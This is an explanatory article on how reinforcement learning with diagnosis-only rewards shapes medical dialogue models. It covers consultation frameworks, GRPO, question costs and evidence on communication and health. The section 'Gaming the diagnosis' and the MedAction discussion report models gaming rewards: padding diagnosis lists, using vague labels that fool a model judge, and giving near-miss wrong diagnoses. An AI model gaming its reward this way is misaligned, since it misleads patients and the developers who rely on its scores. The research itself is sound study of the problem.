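# Training medical dialogue models for correct diagnosis at the expense of good consultation

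## What a consultation has to achieve, and how AI models are trained to hold one

Medical dialogue models are language models that ask patients about their symptoms, suggest a cause and advise on what to do. Developers commonly train them on conversations with simulated patients and score each conversation at the end, most often on whether the model named the right disease. But a consultation runs from the opening complaint to an agreed plan, and it involves more than a diagnosis. Scoring only the diagnosis may change which questions a model asks, how much uncertainty it expresses, what it leaves for the patient to decide and how well it explains itself.

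In an invented example, a 46-year-old bus driver writes to a medical dialogue model because tingling in her right hand keeps waking her at night. The model asks which fingers tingle (the thumb and the two next to it), whether shaking the hand helps (it does), whether her neck hurts, whether she has diabetes or a thyroid condition, and whether her grip has weakened. It correctly diagnoses carpal tunnel syndrome, a squeezed nerve at the wrist. It recommends "nocturnal splinting in a neutral position" for six weeks and tells her to "re-present if thenar weakness develops". She thanks the model and closes the window.

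She wrote because her mother has multiple sclerosis, which began with numb fingers. The model never asked what she was afraid of and she didn't bring it up, so she goes to bed still thinking she has her mother's disease. She buys an elastic wrist support and wears it while driving but takes it off at night, when she should do the reverse. She doesn't know that "thenar" refers to the muscle at the base of the thumb, so she can't watch for the one warning sign the model mentioned.

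### The tasks of a consultation

Medical teachers have long had lists of what went wrong here. One of the most widely used is the Calgary-Cambridge guide, which Suzanne Kurtz and Jonathan Silverman introduced in 1996 and which, according to Iversen, Wolderslund and colleagues (2020), in *Codebook for rating clinical communication skills based on the Calgary-Cambridge Guide*, teachers now use worldwide. It follows the order of a visit. The Irish health service's one-page version, HSE's *The Clinical Consultation*, shows five stages: initiating the conversation, gathering information, physical examination, providing information and planning, and closing. Building the relationship and giving the conversation a structure run alongside all five. (A model that only exchanges text has to do without the physical examination.)

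Under each stage, the guide lists specific things a doctor should do, which can be checked against the bus driver's conversation. The full list in *Calgary Cambridge* has several dozen items, and naming the condition is one of them. While gathering information, the doctor should find out the patient's own ideas about the cause, her concerns, what help she expected and how the problem affects her life. The model did none of this. When explaining, the doctor should give information in small pieces, avoid or explain jargon, and check understanding, for instance by having the patient restate the plan in her own words. Asking her to do that would have exposed the mistake about the splint. The doctor should offer suggestions rather than orders and take the patient's preferences into account until they reach a plan both can accept. Closing includes safety-netting, which means telling the patient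 what to watch for, and when and where to seek help if the diagnosis is wrong or the illness worsens. The model did try to do this, but in words she couldn't use.

A second teaching framework, the Four Habits Model, suggests questions for doctors to ask, such as "What worries you most about this problem?" (reproduced in Rao, Anderson and colleagues, 2010, *Engaging communication experts in a Delphi process to identify patient behaviors*). The stated reasons for asking include uncovering hidden concerns and finding diagnostic clues. The bus driver's answer would have revealed a family history of multiple sclerosis. A careful doctor would want that fact when drawing up the differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, even if carpal tunnel syndrome stayed at the top.

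Where the Calgary-Cambridge guide goes by the order of the talk, Epstein and Street (2007), in *Patient-Centered Communication in Cancer Care*, a monograph for the US National Cancer Institute, go by what the talk is for. Their chapter *A Framework for Patient-Centered Communication in Cancer Care* (2007) sets out six functions:

- fostering healing relationships
- exchanging information
- responding to emotions
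- managing uncertainty
- making decisions
- enabling patients to manage their own care

The functions overlap, as the chapter's example shows. Doctors advise a woman with breast cancer to take tamoxifen for five years. Besides the right prescription, she needs several things to have the best chance of keeping it up. She should trust the team, know the side effects, have ways to handle her fear, understand that no treatment recommendation is certain, have taken part in the decision, and remember the tablets. Good information may raise her trust, and trust may calm her, but if she is very anxious, she may take in little of the information.

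Managing uncertainty is a separate item on the list because more information does not always make a patient less uncertain. Uncertainty can come from too little information, too much information, or a result with several possible interpretations. The doctor then has to explain what is and isn't known, and help the patient cope with the uncertainty that remains.

A patient can take a full part in discussing a decision and still leave the choice to the doctor. Epstein and Street borrow a scale that runs from the clinician deciding, through both deciding together, to the patient deciding with information from the clinician and elsewhere. At every point on it, clinician and patient exchange information and deliberate. Whoever decides, the decision should rest on the patient's values and her understanding of the evidence. Shared decision-making, in the sense of choosing a treatment by combining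 medical evidence with what the patient values, is compatible with this.

### The training loop

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example consultations. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that starts from 1,000 such dialogues; the examples for *TrustMed-RL* (2026) come from two other language models. Imitation teaches the model what a consultation looks like but gives it no practice at deciding for itself what to ask. Developers then use reinforcement learning to provide that practice. The model makes attempts, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PCQC*, call supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on the final diagnosis a common pipeline.

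Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing what to say next. It talks to a simulated patient, which is a language model or program that plays a patient from a written case record. The policy never sees the record and has to learn its contents by asking questions. Some records are designed to make this hard. In one from *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a woman with swollen lips admits to taking "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if the doctor asks which one, and the name reveals the cause. Patient actors could do the same job, but not hundreds of thousands of times.

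A simulated patient can be faithful only to what is in its record. If someone wrote up the bus driver's case as findings and a diagnosis and left out her mother, the simulated patient would have no fear to disclose. A policy that asked about one would get an empty or made-up answer.

Formally, a consultation is a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the patient's true condition is hidden. *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), among others, sets up its training this way. In the notation of *PCQC*, z is all the facts in the case record, and Oₜ is what the policy has seen by turn t, namely the opening complaint and every question and answer since. The policy chooses a question qₜ based on Oₜ alone, and the simulated patient composes an answer aₜ based on z. Adding the question and answer to the conversation gives Oₜ₊₁, and the policy chooses again.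 When the policy stops asking, it commits to a diagnosis ŷ, which a program compares with the reference answer y*.

The policy therefore has to learn what to ask, when it has enough information, and what to do then. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, make the trade-off explicit by subtracting 0.03 from the score for every question. A final action worth 0.90 that took three questions to reach scores 0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81, so a question raises the expected score only if the answer is expected to improve the final action by more than 0.03. If the bus driver's fears were unlikely to change the diagnosis, the best possible policy would not ask about them, and this would not be an error under the scoring rule.

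### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward is a single score at the end of a dialogue, usually for a correct diagnosis. A process reward scores how the model conducted the dialogue, such as which questions it asked. The distinction comes from work on mathematical reasoning, which Murphy and Saenz trace to a 2022 comparison of feedback on final answers with feedback on the reasoning steps.

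Current medical systems mix the two in different proportions. *TrustMed-RL* bases its reward almost entirely on the outcome. Gathering evidence earns nothing by itself, though in cases with medical images a correct diagnosis earns full credit only if the model also obtained the specialist's report. *MedAction* (2026) combines an all-or-nothing reward for the diagnosis with a reward for tests, which the model receives only if its leading hypothesis does not move further from the truth afterwards. In one version of their training, Murphy and Saenz credit each question by how much its answer reduces uncertainty about the hidden condition. Li and colleagues have the model propose several questions at the same point in the conversation and favour those whose answers lead a second model to assign the highest probability to the correct diagnosis.

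All of these process rewards still score a question or a test by how much it helps to find the disease, so they don't guarantee good communication. The last two schemes would reward the bus driver's model for asking "What worries you most?" only to the extent that the answer was relevant to the diagnosis.

To reward empathy or a clear explanation, developers typically use a model judge, a language model that reads the conversation and grades it against written criteria. Both *ResidencyRL* and *DOCTOR-R1* use one. A model judge is faster and cheaper than a panel of clinicians, but its grade is a learned judgement, as Murphy and Saenz point out, and may pass the judge's preferences or biases on to the model being trained.

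### From scores to changes in the model

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, to turn scores into learning. It came out of a 2024 project on mathematics, DeepSeekMath. The policy attempts the same case several times, and because a language model picks its words partly at random, the attempts differ. Each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ. GRPO then computes its advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

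Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of attempts in the group. Training makes an attempt's wording more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it scored above the group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. The method also keeps each update small. Older methods trained a second network to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO doesn't need one because it compares each attempt with the others in its group.

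Suppose a model attempts the bus driver's case eight times, with a reward of 1 for diagnosing carpal tunnel syndrome and 0 for anything else. If six attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +0.58, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −1.73.

Suppose that in one of the six attempts the policy asked what she was afraid of and made sure she understood the splint. That attempt still gets +0.58, the same as the other five. GRPO in this form also doesn't separate good from bad within an attempt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token, a word or piece of a word, receives the same value, and *MedDDC-Eval* (2026) notes that in medical dialogue this means credit goes to the conversation as a whole. If the final diagnosis was right, a shrewd question, a pointless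 one and a line of jargon all become more likely.

If all eight attempts are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the case, however differently the eight conversations treated the patient. (*OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.) This problem is not specific to GRPO. If rᵢ had included a mark for checking understanding, the careful attempt would have scored higher.

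### Why diagnosis became the usual target

Murphy and Saenz observe that reinforcement learning has worked best where a machine can check the output directly, as with a math problem that has a known solution or a program that passes or fails its tests. Diagnosis is the part of a consultation most like these tasks, because it can be checked against a known answer. The 14,256 training cases in *PCQC* come from two collections of medical exam questions, and each case has a set of answer options, so a program can mark the diagnosis without having to decide whether two names mean the same disease.

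The cost of scoring matters as much. Li and colleagues run 32 complete consultations per case when they train with ordinary GRPO. At that rate, one pass through their cases would produce about 456,000 consultations, each needing a score. Comparing an answer with a key costs almost nothing, but clinicians could not feasibly read that many conversations.

Even with unlimited clinicians, it isn't obvious what they should score. Zill, Christalle and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement of Physician-Patient Communication*, found 20 instruments for measuring how doctors talk with patients, no general agreement on how to define what was being measured, and validation studies of mostly fair or poor quality. Iversen and colleagues turned the Calgary-Cambridge guide, a teaching aid never meant for marking, into a marking scheme, and a doctor and a nurse used it with a detailed codebook to rate 83 recorded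 consultations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.74 for the overall score, 0.74 for whether the clinician had negotiated a plan with the patient, and 0.88 for arrangements for the next steps, an item that includes safety-netting. Raters can therefore score some parts of good communication consistently. But agreement was only 0.15 on whether the clinician had checked the patient's understanding, the step that would have saved the bus driver's splint. The raters had few examples to judge, because very few of the clinicians asked patients to repeat back what they had heard.

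## What a reward for the correct diagnosis teaches a model

An outcome reward for diagnosis doesn't measure how well a doctor checked a patient's understanding, which raters may judge differently. Some of the consequences can be calculated from the reward itself, but researchers discovered others only by training models this way.

### Equal rewards for unequal consultations

In the bus driver's case, a careful attempt received no more reward than a careless one with the same diagnosis. Because the reward does not favour either, one might expect training to leave the model's manner unchanged.

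In the simplest model of training, though, the manner more common among right attempts becomes more likely. In this example, one of the same eight attempts is right and careful, five are right and curt, and two are wrong. The policy has only these three options. It keeps a number for each, called its strength, and picks each with a probability proportional to the exponential of that number. Every right attempt has an advantage of about +0.58 and adds equally to the strength of its option, so the five curt attempts add five times as much as the one careful attempt. One update with a step size of 1 raises accuracy from 75% to about 86% but lowers the share of careful attempts from 12.5% to about 11%. If most of the right attempts had been careful, the careful option would have gained instead.

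A real language model has no separate dial for manner, and developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The training settings of both Murphy and Saenz and *MedAction* include one. With this penalty, the best possible policy gives an attempt τ the probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

where π₀(τ) is the starting model's probability of making that attempt, r(τ) is the attempt's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Two attempts with equal rewards have equal exponentials, so they keep the odds they had before reinforcement learning began. At this optimum, kindness and clarity stay where supervised fine-tuning left them, unless they affect the diagnosis. With real patients they might, because someone who feels rushed may leave something out. A simulated patient does that only if its designers built it to.

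### When a question is worth its cost

A reward for the correct diagnosis affects the questions a model asks, because the answers can change its diagnosis. But many training setups also penalize questions. Suppose a patient's symptoms have a 0.02 probability of coming from a dangerous disease and are otherwise harmless, and one question would settle which it is. A correct diagnosis scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking the question subtracts 0.03.

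- Asking earns 1 − 0.03 = 0.97.
- Guessing "benign" earns 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98.

Under the reward the developers chose, the best policy is to guess the diagnosis, and this policy misses the dangerous disease in every patient who has it. Better training wouldn't help, because it would bring the model closer to that policy.

If a missed dangerous disease instead scores −50, guessing earns 0.98 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02 and asking still earns 0.97, so the best policy is to ask. In general, the question is worth asking if p × L > c, where p is the probability that the answer reveals the disease, L is the difference in score between catching it and missing it, and c is the number of points deducted for asking. Here, any score below −0.5 for a missed disease would be enough. For a disease with a probability of 1 in 5,000, however, even −50 isn't enough, since 0.0002 × 51 is about 0.01, less than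 the 0.03 deducted for asking.

Even a severe penalty may not change what GRPO learns, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Suppose that in every group four attempts ask and four guess. If the patient has the harmless condition, asking scores 0.97 and guessing scores 1.00. The mean is 0.985 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so asking has an advantage of −1 and guessing has an advantage of +1. If the patient has the dangerous disease, asking scores 0.97 and guessing scores −50, but after the division the advantages are just +1 and −1. A difference of 51 points therefore has the same effect as a difference of 0.03 points. Harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones 49 to 1, so training discourages asking 49 times for every time it encourages it.

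Without the division, the 49 small pushes would total about 0.7, the single opposing push would be about 25, and the policy would learn to ask. Showing the policy many more dangerous cases would also help. In practice, the attempts in a group differ in other ways, which makes the distortion less extreme, but a developer who sets a heavy penalty for missed emergencies can't assume it will have its full effect in training.

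### Training against a known best policy

Murphy and Saenz built simulated tasks small enough for a program to compute the best possible policy exactly, so they could measure how far a trained model fell short of it. In one task, the policy decides whether to renew a prescription for a blood pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller. In another, it chooses among five actions, including routine evaluation and emergency treatment, for a patient with chest or abdominal pain. In the last, it decides how much blood thinner to give a patient at risk of both clots and bleeding.

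Each case has a hidden state, such as no, moderate or high risk, and a set of yes-or-no findings, 18 of them in the pain task. At each turn the policy either requests one finding or commits to an action, which ends the episode. There is little conversation in this. The policy issues structured commands and a program looks up the answers. The reward is

R = U[μ][a] − 0.03 × n

where n is the number of questions and U is a table, written by the researchers, of what each action a is worth in each hidden state μ. It scores what the policy does about the patient's condition, so it can distinguish a serious mistake from a mild one, which a plain right-or-wrong score for the name of the disease can't do.

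The program that finds the best policy is given all the probabilities. It calculates how each possible answer would change the best action, and the policy stops asking when no remaining question is worth 0.03. In the pain task, this policy asks 3.9 questions on average and scores 0.161 more than the best policy that asks nothing, so under this reward, unlike the one in the worked example, asking questions raises the score.

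Murphy and Saenz trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model from Google, on 300 generated cases per task, with eight attempts in each GRPO group. One version of the training used the reward above and nothing else. Another added credit for informative questions:

R_train = U[μ][a] − 0.03 × n + λ Σ Φₜ

Φₜ is the fall in entropy at turn t, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible hidden states. If two states are equally likely and an answer shows which is true, entropy falls by about 0.69. With λ = 0.2, the question then adds an extra reward of about 0.14. Repeating the question adds nothing. The extra reward applied only during training, and every policy was then evaluated on the same test without it.

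Another version had two phases. In the first, the policy could only ask questions, and it earned reward for gathering evidence from which the hidden state could be inferred. In the second, it chose an action using only that evidence.

For the pain task, the researchers tested each policy on 60 new cases, with twelve attempts per case. In the table, a case counts as solved if at least one attempt came within 0.03 of the best policy's score. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs; rows without a ± figure come from a single policy.

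| Policy | Average score | Average score, high risk | Moderate-risk cases solved | High-risk cases solved | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.098 ± 0.037 | 38% ± 18 | 33% ± 29 | 1.8 ± 0.1 |
| Credit for informative questions | 0.313 ± 0.024 | 0.157 ± 0.057 | 67% ± 10 | 50% ± 0 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |
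| Asking and deciding separated, step 40 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 100% | 4.4 |
| The same, end of training (step 60) | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 50% | 5.0 |

Training with the outcome reward alone raised the average score, but the policy asked fewer questions, when it had already been asking too few. For example, for one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, the best policy gathers four findings, orders emergency treatment and scores 0.83. The trained policy's most common response, in six of twelve attempts, was to ask one question and admit the patient, which scored 0.17. Doctors call this mistake premature closure, which means settling on an answer before gathering enough information.

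Only two of the 60 cases were high-risk, so the large differences in the high-risk columns are weak evidence. "50%" means one patient, and the drop to 33% means that one of three training runs missed that patient. The 35 moderate-risk cases are better evidence, and in those, credit for informative questions raised the share solved from 38% to 67%. The outcome reward alone also did somewhat better than no training, so it wasn't simply harmful. The two methods' average scores are close, with overlapping ranges.

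The separated version looks best at step 40, but the researchers picked that checkpoint using the same 60 cases, which inflates its result. By the end of training, its advantage in the high-risk cases had disappeared and it was asking even more questions. At step 40, it solved only 4% of the cases where the patient had nothing serious, against a comparison figure of 48%, because it kept asking questions when it should have stopped.

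The outcome reward went wrong here for a different reason than in the worked example. The best policy under this reward asks 3.9 questions, so a perfect learner would have learned to ask that many. Murphy and Saenz attribute the shortfall to how GRPO assigns credit. The final score doesn't show which question mattered, whereas leaving a question out avoids a 0.03 penalty every time and does harm only in the few cases where the answer would have changed the action.

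#### How much credit a question should get

In the blood thinner task, Murphy and Saenz varied λ, the weight on informative questions. The best policy there asks about 2.8 questions.

| Training | Questions per case | Average score | Average score, high clot risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76 | −0.022 | 0.396 |
| Outcome reward only (λ = 0) | 1.40 | −0.012 | 0.627 |
| λ = 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 | 0.825 |
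| λ = 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 | 0.556 |
| λ = 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 | 0.446 |

Adjusting λ, the weight on the credit for lowering entropy, can bring the number of questions to almost any level. A useful question in this task lowers entropy by about 0.33, so the credit starts to offset the penalty of 0.03 per question when λ is about 0.1. At that value, the model asks roughly as many questions as the best policy.

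But the policies that asked least also scored best, both overall and for the six patients at high risk of a clot. Murphy and Saenz still classify the outcome-only policy as exploiting the reward, because it treated patients aggressively on little information. A doctor would probably agree with them. That judgement rests on a standard the reward doesn't contain, namely that a treatment should have grounds, and the scores alone would have led a developer to choose the policy they reject. (The stakes in this task were also low. Even perfect questioning would have gained only 0.075 over the best fixed dose.)

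#### Starting from good habits

Reinforcement learning usually follows supervised fine-tuning, so its effect on a model's existing habits may matter more than what it teaches from scratch. In the prescription task, Murphy and Saenz first fine-tuned the model on example work-ups, after which it asked 2.8 questions per case and scored 0.195 on the seven high-risk cases. Reinforcement learning on the outcome then raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431 and cut its questions to 1.3 per case. Its score on the high-risk cases fell to 0.032, below the 0.151 the model scored before either stage of training.

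Credit for informative questions didn't prevent this. It kept the high-risk score at 0.205 early in training, but by the end the policy was asking 1.6 questions and scoring 0.043. These are single runs on a handful of patients, but they are discouraging for anyone hoping that a model will keep the habits it learned from good examples, because training for a better average score removed the caution this model had learned.

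Bad habits were also hard to correct. Murphy and Saenz fine-tuned a model for the pain task on examples that included too few emergencies, then tested it on 200 cases, 14 of them emergencies. Its average was good overall, at 0.337, but was −0.285 on the emergencies. For each of the 14, at least one attempt in twelve was nearly perfect, so reinforcement learning had good attempts to reward. Training with credit for informative questions raised the emergency average to 0.092, but the model solved only 2 of the 14. It had learned to avoid the worst outcomes without learning the right procedure. The version that separated asking from deciding solved 5, but it asked far too many questions of patients with nothing serious.

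All these results come from one small model and invented cases. Findings are either present or absent, the simulator is never vague or mistaken, and no clinician validated the table of values for each action. The experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can raise an average score while making the questioning worse, but they can't show how often that happens in larger systems or how it would affect patients.

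### Gaming the diagnosis

A model can also raise its score without getting better at diagnosis. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pathology cases. The model read a patient's history and a description of a tissue sample, listed up to ten possible diagnoses and requested further tests. A larger language model judged whether the true diagnosis was on the list.

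The policy learned two tricks. It added rare diseases to every patient's list, because one of them was the answer in a few training cases. It also used labels so broad that the judge accepted them as matches for many different diseases. In a consultation, the first trick would mean mentioning a brain tumour to everyone with a headache. The second would mean telling people they have "an inflammatory condition", which is likely to be correct but too vague to help them much.

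Hua and colleagues responded with a penalty of 0.3 for such answers and a better-informed judge. For some cases the original report lists the diseases that doctors had considered and ruled out. The judge now saw that list, and if a label fitted most of the diseases on it, the label was too vague to count. They also changed the reward itself. If the correct diagnosis is in position i on a list of length m, it earns

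e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−m/τ))

where τ is a setting that controls how much a long list costs. With τ = 1.5, a correct diagnosis in first place earns 1 if it stands alone, about 0.56 if two others follow it and about 0.49 if nine do. An all-or-nothing reward would give 1 in each case, so padding the list would cost nothing. Models that Hua and colleagues trained with the all-or-nothing reward listed 9.6 diagnoses on average, nearly the maximum, and got the final diagnosis right in 31.4% of cases. With the new reward, and τ set lower for the first list than for the final answer, the lists shrank to 7.4 and final accuracy rose to 38.2%.

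Some padding still remained. For a growth on a 96-year-old woman's eyelid, the trained model listed ten candidates, eight of which began with the word "metastatic". One was metastatic lipoma, but a lipoma is a benign lump of fat that doesn't spread. The true diagnosis, Kaposi sarcoma, wasn't on the list. The model then requested "PCR", a method for detecting genetic material, without naming what to look for. A real laboratory would have had to ask, but the simulator, which works from the true diagnosis, reported a positive result for HHV-8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma. The model's final answer was correct, so a reward for the final diagnosis alone would give this work-up full marks.

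Partial credit for near misses also causes problems. *MedAction* tried rewarding diagnoses that resembled the correct one, and the model soon began giving wrong diagnoses that involved the right organ. Rewarding tests that resembled the documented ones led it to order tests with similar names but different uses.

### Rewarding the choice of tests

*MedAction* tests how rewarding a model for something other than the correct diagnosis affects its diagnostic accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose language model, on example work-ups and then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on 2,896 cases from published reports. The model could order one test per turn for up to eight turns. They ran the reinforcement learning with three different rewards and measured diagnostic accuracy on two sets of cases, the second made up of rare diseases.

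| Reward | MedR-Bench | MedAction-300-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 69% | 64% |
| Diagnosis, plus overlap with the tests in the case report | 75% | 73% |
| Diagnosis, plus overlap, counting only tests that did not lead the model further astray | 77% | 73% |

Fine-tuning alone had brought the model to 55% on the first set. The diagnosis reward then added 14 points, most of the 22-point improvement, and credit for well-chosen tests added the other 8. Even a developer who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to reward part of the process. To keep test credit from outweighing the reward for a correct diagnosis, *MedAction* caps it at 0.4, against 1 for the diagnosis.

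The two test rewards lead to nearly equal accuracy. By the end of training, however, 15.2% of tests under plain overlap were followed by a worse leading hypothesis, compared with 4.6% under the stricter version. This difference would hardly affect a diagnosis score, but it might matter to the patients who have the tests.

Neither reward directly measures good test ordering. Case reports mention only some of the tests a sensible doctor might order, and the simulator returns "unavailable" for the rest, so ordering them earns no reward. The developers also needed a small bonus for varied behaviour, because without it the policy drifted towards ordering the same common panels whatever the patient's complaint.

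### The case for aiming at the diagnosis

There are good reasons to base the reward mainly on the diagnosis. A patient who gets a kind, clear explanation of the wrong disease may be worse off than one who gets a brusque explanation of the right one. A model has to ask good questions to reach the right diagnosis, so rewarding accuracy should also teach it much of how to question a patient. Diagnostic accuracy is also easier to check than empathy.

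Some of *MedAction*'s results support the link between accuracy and good inquiry. A clinician who didn't know which model was which reviewed work-ups by a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model before and after supervised training on filtered examples. Accuracy rose from 44% to 66%, appropriate tests rose from 40% to 67%, and redundant tests fell from 49% to 18%.

The most impressive example is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and weigh each test's value against its price. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) test it on SDBench, which they built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a short summary of the case and has to request any other information before it commits to a diagnosis. According to Microsoft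 AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the benchmark measures diagnostic accuracy and the resources spent. OpenAI's o3 model alone reached 78.6% accuracy and spent an average of $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO reached 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184 when set to prioritize accuracy.

*Science* published the study in October 2026. MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports 83% accuracy for MAI-DxO, 22% for doctors working without references and 36% for doctors with textbooks and a web search. On emergency department cases it was 80% against 47%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the doctors were internists and general practitioners, and a hospital would send such hard cases to specialists or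 a team, an objection 박 credits to TechCrunch. The study also used simulations rather than consultations with real patients (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026). A study with real patients has begun at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

MAI-DxO combines high accuracy with restraint in testing, but it wasn't trained with a reward for accuracy, so it can't show that such a reward produces restraint. As Murphy and Saenz point out, it organises the work of an existing model without changing the model's parameters. Its results even suggest that a reward for accuracy would not produce restraint. The o3 model alone costs more than three times as much as the cheaper version of MAI-DxO, but their accuracy differs by only 1.3 points, so a reward for correct diagnosis would score them almost the same.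 Microsoft's researchers got the savings by explicitly counting the cost of tests.

The argument from good questions holds for questions whose answers might change the diagnosis, provided the expected gain outweighs the drawbacks of asking and training finds the better policy. These questions make up a large part of taking a history. They include questions about red flags, the symptoms that suggest a dangerous condition, as long as missing such a condition is penalized heavily enough. They don't include questions about the bus driver's fears or what treatment she could live with.

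A diagnosis written in free text usually needs a judge to check it, and Hua and colleagues' model learned to exploit the judge they used. Right-or-wrong scoring also rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded conclusion.

The argument is weakest for what comes after the diagnosis. Once the policy has committed to ŷ, nothing it says afterwards can change the reward, so training can improve how it explains the condition, chooses a treatment with the patient and safety-nets only incidentally. Developers can score these steps separately, as Lai and colleagues did with DOCTOR-R1, but many training setups end before the model reaches them. In Murphy and Saenz's tasks, the episode ends when the policy commits to an action. *MedAction*'s model finishes by giving the name of a disease between two tags and never has to explain the diagnosis to a patient.

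## How doctors' communication affects patients' health

A reward based only on the diagnosis leaves out most of what a doctor tells a patient. This omission matters more if the way doctors talk affects their patients' health. Most studies have found that patients do better when their doctors communicate well, but most of these studies only observed what doctors and patients were already doing. Randomized trials that changed how some doctors or patients talked usually found small benefits, and sometimes none.

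### Routes from talk to health

*Pathways from Communication to Health Outcomes*, another chapter of Epstein and Street's monograph on cancer care, describes how a conversation could change someone's health. Sometimes the conversation helps directly. News that a test was normal can relieve a patient's anxiety at once, and a frightened patient in hospital may sleep and eat better after a clear, encouraging explanation.

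They think communication usually affects health through intermediate steps. Their example is again a woman offered tamoxifen, but this one is reluctant to start it. If she feels able to ask questions, her doctor is more likely to explain the drug clearly. That may make her trusting enough to take it, and the drug may prolong her life. Adherence, or how closely a patient follows the agreed treatment, is one of the later steps here. Communication can also improve health through better access to care, support from family, the patient's ability to handle her emotions, or a better choice of treatment.

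Any of these steps can fail. The bus driver's model recommended a suitable splint, but she misunderstood when to wear it, so it didn't help her. Epstein and Street point out that a kind remark such as "This must have been difficult for you" comforts some patients but seems patronizing to others.

They call much of their account speculative, because few studies have measured the steps. In one trial they discuss, researchers coached cancer patients to ask questions about managing their pain, and the coached patients later reported less pain than the others. The two groups didn't differ in how much they knew or how well they followed their treatment, so neither seems to explain the result. Perhaps the coaching gave patients confidence, or perhaps they told their doctors more about the pain and got better prescriptions. This makes it hard to design a reward, because nobody knows which part of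 the conversation helped.

Some people also think communication matters only if it improves something else, such as health, while others think listening to patients and explaining things to them is part of good care even if their health stays the same. Epstein and Street cite research in which most patients took the second view. If those patients are right, no clinical trial that measures only health could show that a curt model is good enough. A developer who has to choose between a clearer explanation and an extra point of diagnostic accuracy would still want to know how much each affects health.

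### Why correlations mislead

Griffin, Kinmonth and colleagues (2004), in *Effect on Health-Related Outcomes of Interventions to Alter the Interaction Between Patients*, report that in observational research, patients' symptoms tend to resolve more often when doctors discuss their concerns, give them suitable information and involve them in choosing a treatment. These patients also tend to follow treatment better and need fewer repeat visits. Howick, Mittoo and colleagues (2020), in *A price tag on clinical empathy?*, mention observational studies that link empathic care to lower mortality. But these associations could arise in several ways even if communication had no effect on health.

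Patients' health may affect how they and their doctors communicate. Patients who are doing well may be more pleasant to talk to, which may make their doctors warmer, while very sick patients may say less. *Physician–patient communication in rheumatology* (Georgopoulou, Prothero and D'Cruz, 2018) reviewed ten studies, including one of 713 patients in which those in poorer health trusted their rheumatologist slightly less. In another, of 79 people with lupus, each extra point on a scale of active participation was associated with about 7% less organ damage. The disease itself may explain this association, because lupus damages organs over years, so some of the damage was probably there before the visit, and patients worn out by the disease may not have the energy to ask many questions.

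A third factor may also influence both how patients communicate and their health. *Exploring Communication Dynamics Between Patients and Healthcare Providers in Oncology* (Justin, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 studies of recorded cancer consultations. Younger patients, White patients and those with more education tended to be more active or to ask more questions. Age and education also affect health, so they may explain part of any difference in health between active and passive patients.

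#### Patients who rate both the doctor and themselves

The most common weakness is that the same person supplies both measurements. In *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, patients rated both their general practitioner's empathy and their own satisfaction. In face-to-face visits, the odds of being satisfied were about 36 times as high for patients who gave high empathy scores as for those who gave low ones. If half of the low group had been satisfied, 97% of the high group would have been. Few treatments have effects this large, so it is more likely that both questions mostly measured the patient's opinion of the visit.

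A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose a patient's general mood accounts for 35% of the variation in how she rates her doctor and 35% of the variation in how she describes her own behaviour. Suppose also that nothing else connects the two. The correlation between them will then be

√0.35 × √0.35 = 0.35

Keshtkar, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the relationship between healthcare practitioners' communication and patient adherence to treatment*, found an average correlation of 0.35 between communication and adherence across eight surveys, all of which relied on patients' own reports of their adherence. A correlation of this size could arise even if communication had no effect on adherence. Patients' mood might explain it instead, though this hasn't been proven.

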